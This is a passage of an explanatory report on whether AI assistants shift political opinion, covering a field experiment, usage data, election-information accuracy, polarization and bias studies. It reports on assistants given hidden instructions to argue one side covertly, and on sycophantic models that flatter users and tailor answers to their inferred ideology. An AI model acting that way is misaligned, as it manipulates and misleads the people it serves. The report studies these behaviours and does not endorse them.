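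The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the eight weeks of hidden arguments. The hidden arguments' effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and none of the seven weekly surveys during that time detected an effect.

The survey experiments' measurements seem to have been accurate. A five-point scale runs from 1 to 5, so 0.49 points is about 12% of its length. That is close to the 9 to 12 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for leading models on a scale from 0 to 100.

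### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see at least one mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention, and the assistant had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

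Low exposure accounts for only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the argument, the effect on those who did must have been about twice the average:

0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

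More exposure didn't change opinions more either. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the assistant would have to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Opinions moved no more in the high-exposure group than in the low-exposure group. This range is narrow, so the study can't show what 20 such conversations would do.

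The researchers' explanation is that a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument full of facts. In a separate experiment on Prolific to check that their models could persuade, a single conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Both effects are larger than the 0.36 SD among the registered voters, whose answers may have become fixed because they had been asked about basic income every week. People who take surveys regularly may also be easier to persuade than these voters. If so, the earlier survey experiments overstate the effect of even an open conversation.

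The timing of the measurements also favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, but the hidden arguments could be up to eight weeks old. The estimated effect of the hidden arguments was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within seven days of it. An effect that fades over time would produce this pattern, but the figures are only suggestive because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about.

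The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. If 40% lasted, as in the British experiments, the remaining effect would be about 0.14 SD, four times the effect of the hidden arguments instead of ten.

### What users noticed

Participants who had the slanted assistant were more likely than the comparison group to say that their assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). They trusted it about as much as the comparison group trusted theirs, and used it just as much during the study, when they were paid to use it.

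Velez and colleagues conclude that quiet persuasion hurts a company's business, because a company that raised politics more often or argued harder would be easier to catch. Participants in the open conversation rated that chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them, which supports this conclusion. But stated willingness to use a product fell by only 0.11 SD, and people who have used one assistant for years may put up with more before they switch.

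The researchers give reasons why their result could overstate or understate the real-world effect. It could be an overstatement because they picked a subject on which opinions change easily, paid people to use the assistant and nudged them toward economic topics. They expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

The estimate could be too low because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and deliberately kept them restrained. They didn't use persuasion training of the sort Hackenburg and colleagues found effective, or feed the assistant slanted sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks and had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material.

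The sample was also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand invited people joined, and 52% of those in the experiment were Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states. That may matter less than usual on this issue, because the assistant argued against whatever each person already thought.

The experiment is strong evidence against the common fear that a company could change public opinion a lot by having its assistant slip in an occasional sentence. It is much weaker evidence about people who go to an assistant for political advice, since they would be starting the long conversation themselves.

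### How often people raise politics

People rarely start political conversations with assistants. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for.

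Velez and colleagues found much the same on their own platform, where 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that political use of Claude rose sharply as the election arrived. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide.

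Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had used ChatGPT to choose candidates for mayor and several other offices. If assistants do change votes, they seem most likely to do so in small local races, where voters ask for a recommendation and often know too little about the candidates to disagree with it.

Surveys make political use look far more common than conversation logs do.

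| What the figure counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US Claude conversations about elections or voting | Late September 2026 | 0.51% |
| The same | Election Day 2026 | More than 5% |
| US adults who used a chatbot for information about the election | 2026 | 8% |
| Eligible UK voters who used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote | Week before the 2024 election | 13% |

The figures don't conflict, because the logs measure the share of conversations that are political, while the surveys measure the share of people who have used AI for politics. Someone who has 200 conversations with an assistant in a month and uses one to look up a candidate can truthfully tell a pollster that they used AI for the election, though that conversation is only 0.5% of their total. The British figure comes from a survey of 2,499 people in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively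 as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Claude is also only one assistant, and many people use it mainly for work.

Definitions can change the answer by a factor of ten. The Free Systems newsletter article *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, in which each conversation was sorted under its main subject. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

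Eight states in the data held primaries in May, and the article compares them with 22 states that voted later. It estimates that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. It uses the increase in Oregon, where turnout was highest, to forecast that politics would make up about 0.7% of Claude conversations nationally around the November election.

That forecast is far below Anthropic's figures for Election Day, but the two can't be compared fairly. Anthropic counted every conversation that touched on politics, on the busiest day. The forecast covered only conversations mainly about politics, over a less precisely defined period. Anthropic would need to release the same data for the autumn to settle whether the forecast was too low.

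### Do assistants inform voters or mislead them?

Most people who raise politics with an assistant want information, so the quality of that information may matter more than how well the assistant argues.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a series of randomized trials in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared chatbots with ordinary web searches. The 2,858 participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again.

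Both groups came to believe true claims more and false claims less, by almost the same amount. This held on all four subjects, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. The result seems to conflict with the false claims in the *Science* experiments. The difference may be that these participants were looking for answers and the models were not arguing an assigned side. The institute notes that the trials used short sessions, took place in one country and tested a handful of models.

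Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, tested whether a chatbot helps people understand what is on their ballot. Ahead of California's November 2024 vote, they recruited 1,463 Californians and gave each one questions about one of three proposals, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult the state's official voter guide, and the other half could ask BallotBot, a chatbot that used a small OpenAI model and drew its answers from the same guide.

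The chatbot did not change people's accuracy on basic questions, which they could answer from the first lines of the guide. On questions that required reading further, its users were 18% more accurate and 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to learn about other proposals when given the chance.

A week later, participants took a similar quiz without either tool, and the two groups scored the same. People had found answers more easily but didn't remember more of them, as research on search engines and memory would suggest. This wouldn't matter to a voter who fills in a ballot at home with the chatbot open, but it suggests that such tools won't make the public better informed in any lasting way. Ash and colleagues also found no clear effect on whether people voted or which way.

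Unlike BallotBot, ordinary assistants often don't have the right document available. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries, on questions voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

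About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three quarters of the clear errors across all the questions in the test. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

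Voting rules are hard for a model trained on text from across the internet to get right. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places vary by state, county and precinct, and change with every election. A model can therefore send a voter to the wrong place by giving an answer that is correct for another state or for 2024.

Error rates depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions, including those about candidates and policies. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

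Neither test had a comparison group. The British trials suggest that people who research political issues with a chatbot end up no worse informed than people who use a search engine, but nobody has run the same comparison for voting rules. The October test therefore shows how often the answers were wrong, but not how many people missed a deadline because of them.

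## Do assistants make people more or less polarized?

An assistant can change many people's opinions without changing how polarized a country is. Polarization depends on whether the assistant moves people who disagree closer together or further apart. In 2026 several writers predicted that assistants would bring people's views closer together, while others predicted that they would strengthen each user's existing views.

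### The case that assistants draw people together

The philosopher Dan Williams has argued that social media ended elites' control over which opinions people hear, and he thinks language models will partly reverse that. In a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, he called them a "technocratising" force that shifts influence back towards experts. His explanation, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), is mainly commercial. AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and highly partisan or false answers would make the product worse and invite lawsuits. Kotran adds that developers build first for business customers, such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers.

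In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews compares assistants with American television news. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts, so people who disagreed about politics still heard much the same account of events. Matthews thinks assistants resemble the networks because they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, even though Elon Musk's company built it, and Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

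According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, this similarity is to be expected because a handful of companies train their models on largely the same text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. Newspapers and academic journals are heavily over-represented in that text.

Matthews doesn't assume the shared view would be correct. The networks' consensus was narrow, and in 1961 the head of CBS fired a journalist for siding with the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. Williams calls his thesis highly speculative and based mainly on his own use of chatbots, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*.

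### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist, tried to quantify the idea in a *Financial Times* article of 28 March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies his data as the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who thinks the analysis is poor, describes the method in UnHerd (2026).

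Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, each of them a language model playing a person, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of survey data. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with the main assistants. To estimate the effect, he averaged each user's starting opinion with the assistant's response:

new opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × assistant's response

He concluded that assistants nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that match expert opinion.

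The result depends largely on the formula. For example, two invented users at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale are 60 points apart.

| Assistant's responses to the two users | Their new opinions | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to both | 25 and 73 | 48 |
| 30 and 70 (leaning towards each user) | 22 and 78 | 56 |
| 20 and 80 (each user's own view) | 20 and 80 | 60 |
| 10 and 90 (a more extreme version of each view) | 18 and 82 | 64 |

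Under this rule, the gap shrinks whenever the assistant's responses are closer together than the users' views are. The simulation is therefore useful for testing whether assistants respond differently to people with different politics, but it can't show whether real people change their views, because the 20% weight assumes they do.

Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing the *Science* study of persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues. Rosen-Birch points out that the models in that study were told to persuade people, which ordinary assistants are not. Even with those instructions, the models' effect shrank by more than half within a month, and in the eight-week field experiment, occasional hidden arguments had almost no effect.

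Language models also tend to be agreeable, so a partisan simulated by one probably changes its position sooner than a stubborn person would and puts less pressure on the assistant to change its own.

### The case that assistants drive people apart

The opposite prediction, that assistants will make people more polarized, rests on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel expect advertising to strengthen this tendency. In their account, Facebook polarized people unintentionally, because it ranked posts by engagement to sell advertising and divisive posts held people's attention.

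OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users in February 2026, and within six weeks the ads were earning more than $100 million a year on an annualized basis. The company states that ads do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that ads can shape the product without advertisers influencing the answers, because a company that earns money from attention will gradually design its product around whatever keeps people talking, which rarely includes challenging them.

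Kotran and Williams consider customers who pay for accuracy, while Brady and Finkel consider customers who give their time instead of money. OpenAI has both kinds, and nobody outside the company knows which will shape ChatGPT more.

There is good experimental evidence that chatbots harden people's opinions by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants in the first discussed gun control with chatbots based on GPT-4o, and the second added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme in their positions and more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them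 did the reverse, but people preferred the agreeable one and tended to think it was unbiased.

These results contradict Burn-Murdoch's formula, in which hearing your own opinion repeated back changes nothing. Rathje and colleagues attribute the shift to one-sided facts. Someone who mildly favours gun control and asks an agreeable chatbot about it hears several new arguments in favour and none against, so it is fairly reasonable for them to become more confident.

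Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts instead of politics in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. In the 2025 preprint, people felt about 25% more in the right after a live chat about a real conflict. People trusted the sycophantic models and preferred them, which gives companies a reason to keep them sycophantic.

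A person who becomes more certain of being right in a quarrel with a sister might also become more certain of their views about the opposing political party, but these experiments didn't test that.

They also don't show how much ordinary assistants flatter people about politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Simulated partisans talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology, and both assistants adjusted their answers to the ideology they inferred. Matthews is therefore wrong if he means that everyone gets the same answer. He could still be right about convergence, because an assistant that leans a little towards each user, as with the responses of 30 and 70 above, gives answers closer together than the users' own opinions.

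### Chatbots built to reduce hostility

Several teams have tried to use chatbots to make people less polarized, and they usually succeed for about an hour. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 Americans chatted with a bot that either argued against one of their most polarized views, on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, or discussed something nonpolitical. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views. If the bot also acknowledged their position and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, too.

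In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a study from the German economic research institute ZEW, Johannes Walter (2025) told GPT-4o to move people to the midpoint of a seven-point scale of opinion on American support for Ukraine. All 811 participants started away from the midpoint. Among those who talked to this bot for up to six minutes, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. A month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, they were still closer to the midpoint than the comparison group. Their feelings towards people with very different opinions hadn't changed, though they reported understanding them better.

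The chatbot in Walter's comparison group had instructions to make participants feel validated and leave more confident in their opinion, which is close to a definition of sycophancy. Yet the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group stayed the same. The bot was also supposed to be a neutral facilitator, so it may have flattered people without giving them one-sided facts. That would fit the explanation Rathje and colleagues give for their own results.

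In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter assigned 838 people to GPT-4o, to human persuaders who earned a $1 bonus if they succeeded, or to a written list of the same arguments. All three were about equally persuasive. Participants enjoyed the AI conversation most, but the arguments themselves persuaded them, and a written list was enough to convey those.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. The baseline was a chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them, because that is the kind of political conversation people have most often.

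Affective polarization was 47.5 points at the start. After the conversations, it was 5.3 points lower among people who had met an opponent who agreed with them than among people who had met an ally who agreed with them, mostly because they warmed to the other party. It was 3.1 points lower among people who had met an ally who disagreed, mostly because they cooled towards their own party. People also came to think that the parties were closer on the issue, but their own positions did not move. At least four weeks later, nearly all of these differences had disappeared. The study had no group without a political conversation, so part of the difference could come from the agreeable ally making people more partisan.

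Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans, using a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. In the study that followed people over time, Democrats who spent five minutes asking a simulated Republican about environmental policy rated Republicans 9.75 degrees warmer than Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. A week later the difference was about 1 degree and no longer statistically significant, although a pooled analysis of two studies found a small remaining effect.

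One of their studies measured behaviour. After five minutes with the simulated opponent, 67% of participants chose to talk to a real member of the other party instead of spending three minutes contemplating their own death, compared with 61% of the cats-and-dogs group.

The simulated partisans had somewhat more extreme views than real Republicans or Democrats, but they still made people's beliefs about the other side more accurate. Democrats had started out so wrong about Republicans' environmental views that even an exaggerated version of those views was closer to the truth.

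In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting, and another 58 wrote an essay alone. Some people defended their own view against the AI, while others had to argue against their own view as the AI defended it. Those who defended their own view moved towards the other side on the issue, and the gap between their ratings of the two sides fell by about 0.3 SD. These effects were weaker among people who argued against their own view. The improvement in feelings had vanished by the start of the next session two weeks later, though that session covered a new topic. Across all the versions, arguing with the AI did not reduce affective polarization significantly more than writing an essay did, but the essay group was too small for a precise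 comparison.

| Study | Feelings about the other side | Own position on the issue | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hruschka and Appel | Warmer, if the bot was receptive | Less extreme | Measured only after the chat |
| Walter | Almost no change | More moderate | At least a month, on Ukraine |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 to 5 points less polarized | No change | Nearly all gone after a month |
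| Lira Luttges and colleagues | About 10 degrees warmer | Not an outcome | Mostly gone after a week |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gap smaller by about 0.3 SD | Moved towards the other side | Feelings back to the start after two weeks |

Warmer feelings faded in every study with a follow-up. The effect on positions lasted in Walter's study, but it covered only one topic, and the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that changes in positions last longer than changes in feelings.

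### Why these chatbots are a poor guide to ordinary assistants

All of these chatbots had instructions that no popular assistant has, such as to pose as a Republican when talking to a Democrat or to move people toward the middle of a scale. The researchers also paid people to take part, and either chose the subject or kept the conversation on it. In ordinary use, people decide whether to bring up politics, and they rarely do.

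People would probably avoid a depolarizing assistant if offered one. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much unpleasantness partisans would accept to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with the other side. On average, partisans treated the conversation as equivalent to 9.65 minutes of contemplating their own death if it was with a human, and 5.06 minutes if it was with an AI. The lower figure for AI is good news, as the researchers say, but partisans were still strongly averse to the conversation. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues also found conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, and people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred a chatbot that agreed with them.

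The sycophancy experiments have a similar weakness, because researchers set up the agreeable chatbots too. Ordinary assistants probably fall somewhere between a bot built to flatter and one built to challenge. The experiments show that both kinds can change attitudes, but not where ChatGPT or Gemini falls between them, which can change with an update.

### How both predictions could come true

Assistants may draw most people together while pushing a minority apart, depending on how they use them. Matthews's biggest doubt about his own prediction is sycophancy, but he suspects that it mainly affects a few users who have given the assistant a lot of context. If assistants brought people on opposite sides 1 point closer among 95% of users and pushed them 10 points further apart among the other 5%, the average gap would shrink by 0.45 points (0.95 − 0.5). There would also be more extremists,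 so both sides of the debate could point to real evidence.

Assistants might also affect people's factual beliefs and their opinions of each other differently. Two political opponents who ask whether a video shows what a politician claims will probably get the same answer. If each then spends half an hour explaining why the other side disgusts them, the assistant may sympathise with both. They would agree more about what happened but dislike each other as much as before, or more.

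An agreeable assistant's effect on polarization also depends on what it replaces. It could be less polarizing than a social media feed but more polarizing than a newspaper, so its effect would differ between a 25-year-old who gets news from social media and a 70-year-old who reads a newspaper.

### What would favour each prediction

The most useful evidence would come from surveys that interview the same people every year, starting before they use assistants regularly. Convergence would look more likely if, over about five years, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed more among people who started using assistants for information than among similar people who didn't. The gap should narrow most on questions where experts largely agree, such as whether vaccines are safe, and least on questions of value, such as abortion. If everyone moved in the same direction by the same amount,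 the gap would be unchanged, so that would not count as convergence.

Divergence would look more likely if heavy users on both sides became more extreme and more certain over the same years, and if the change was largest among those whose assistants stored the most information about them. Regular audits could check whether Democrats and Republicans who ask the same question get answers that differ more each year. If they do, Matthews's comparison with network television would no longer hold.

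Brady and Finkel's argument also implies that opinions should harden more among users of ad-funded assistants than among paying subscribers. Subscribers are probably richer and more likely to use assistants for work, so researchers would need to compare how much each group's opinions had changed since its members started using assistants. Even then, some of the difference could come from who subscribes.

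## Do a model's slant and stereotypes pass to its users?

Researchers have often measured the slant in what models write, and journalists sometimes report the results as findings about public opinion. Forecasting public attitudes also requires knowing how far slanted text moves its readers' views. The effect of a single text seems to be small, and researchers have mostly measured it within minutes of reading.

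### Three ways to measure slant

The oldest way to measure a model's slant is to give it a political questionnaire with fixed answers, such as the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. OpenAI objects in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that such tests cover only a small part of everyday use. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often took a different position when they could answer freely than when they were forced to pick an option.

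Before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that the answers weren't what people see in ChatGPT because the researchers had used its developer interface.

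A second method is to ask models ordinary open questions and have people judge the answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left.

*The Washington Post* used the same approach in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model answered in 30 words, and a reporter noted whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini did so in 7%. Even the model from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, did so in half of its answers. These results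 depend on one reporter's scoring, and a 30-word limit forces a model to leave things out.

The third method, paired prompts, tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike. A tester might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, then for one defending the Republicans', and compare their depth and evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, graded by another model. Anthropic's own Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

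| Test | GPT | Grok | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of candidate, October 2026 | 97% Democrat | 92% Republican | not tested | not tested |
| *Washington Post*, June 2026: answers with only left / only right arguments | 80% / 3% | 40% / 33% | 43% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, November 2025: even-handed pairs | 89% | 96% | 94–95% | 97% |
| Swedish political issues, autumn 2026 | mostly neutral | departs from the middle | near the middle | near the middle |

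### Why the methods disagree

Grok looks strongly Republican in one row of the table, slightly left of centre in another and almost perfectly even-handed in a third. Different versions of Grok explain some of this, but the tests also measure different things. A model that writes equally good essays for either side when asked will do well on paired prompts, but it can still give only the left-wing arguments in answer to a neutral question. Grok's score from the *Post* is also ambiguous. Schorr counts it among the most balanced models because its one-sided answers went in both directions, but only 27% of its answers gave both sides.

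Whether a model looks slanted also depends on which political centre it is compared with. The last row of the table comes from Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish issues. The researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish and American political centres differ, so a model that is centrist in Sweden could look left-wing in the United States.

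Models also search the web, and what they find may slant their answers. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when asked about that year's Senate races. Grok often used *The New York Times*, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic provide little evidence about this, since OpenAI left out web search and Anthropic used one short prompt at a time.

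### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as giving political opinions as its own or covering one side more fully. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores of two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

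OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

Anthropic's later models have scored higher on its even-handedness test. The company reported 95% and 96% for two models in April 2026 and 99% for its 5.5 models in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That automated news site also ran a smaller test, in which two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

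Using a model as the grader introduces judgements that are easy to miss. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, more often than human graders agreed with one another (85%). But two models trained on similar text may agree only because they share a slant. They differed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

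The open-question tests are probably the most relevant to forecasting, because people mostly ask assistants for information and hardly ever ask whom to vote for. The models also lean left most consistently on these tests.

### What readers take from a slanted text

Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell, Keitaro Okura and Thomas Davidson ran the most direct test of whether this everyday slant passes to readers. Dolan (2026) describes their experiment with 1,912 Americans in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Participants read short summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for more academic representation of ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries written with a deliberate liberal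 or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in tone and emphasis.

Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's response to a neutral request averaged 3.57. The 0.10-point difference is a fortieth of the scale's length and about a fifth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

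The deliberately liberal summaries shifted the opinions of readers of every political leaning, while the conservative ones mostly influenced conservatives. Karell expects that summaries of well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, would have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about those events. He also suggests that small effects might accumulate over many uses, which the experiment didn't test. An assistant's slant may also vary by subject.

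The comparison was with Wikipedia, so the opinions of someone who would otherwise have learned about the strike from a union's website might have shifted in the opposite direction.

### Slanted help with writing

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that quietly suggested arguments for one side. These participants were about twice as likely to argue that side as people without the assistant, and their answers in a later survey also shifted toward it.

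Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty while the assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The suggestions had more effect when people saw them while writing than when they read similar ones as plain text, possibly because people who accept a suggested sentence come to see it as their own argument. Both teams measured attitudes right after the writing task, so we don't know from these experiments whether the change lasted.

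Help with writing can change public debate even if no writer changes their mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined models that rewrite people's draft posts, a service LinkedIn already offers. The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and kept only the rewritten posts that stayed on the author's side. Even among these, one of Google's Gemma models made posts on feminism systematically more favourable than the originals. Readers would therefore see more support for feminism than the writers had expressed in their drafts.

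### Errors and stereotypes that outlast the machine

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested in 2023 whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop getting its help. Volunteers classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease, and some received suggestions from an AI that was systematically wrong about one type of image. After the suggestions stopped, those volunteers kept making the same mistake, and made it more often than people who had never had the AI's help. The task was unfamiliar and gave volunteers no reason to defend a prior view, whereas people have much more experience and much stronger feelings when they consider questions about women or immigrants.

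In a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants were shown several men and women of different races and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterward. The share hardly changed in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

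There is little evidence on how long these effects last, and some of it comes from studies of ordinary images. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had 450 people search Google for occupations, some through image results and others through text. Those who saw images had stronger gender stereotypes about the jobs afterward, and their implicit bias was still higher three days later.

That result is a little surprising, because implicit bias usually returns to its earlier level. In a 2016 study of more than 6,000 people, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises for reducing implicit racial bias. All nine worked immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. If those effects fade that quickly, the effect of seeing stereotyped pictures once may too. Daily exposure could be different, and a field experiment with a biased image generator would be a good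 way to find out.

### Conversations that reduce prejudice

Talking can also make people less prejudiced. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The canvassers were human and the voters had opened the door to them, so conversations with a language model may not have the same effect.

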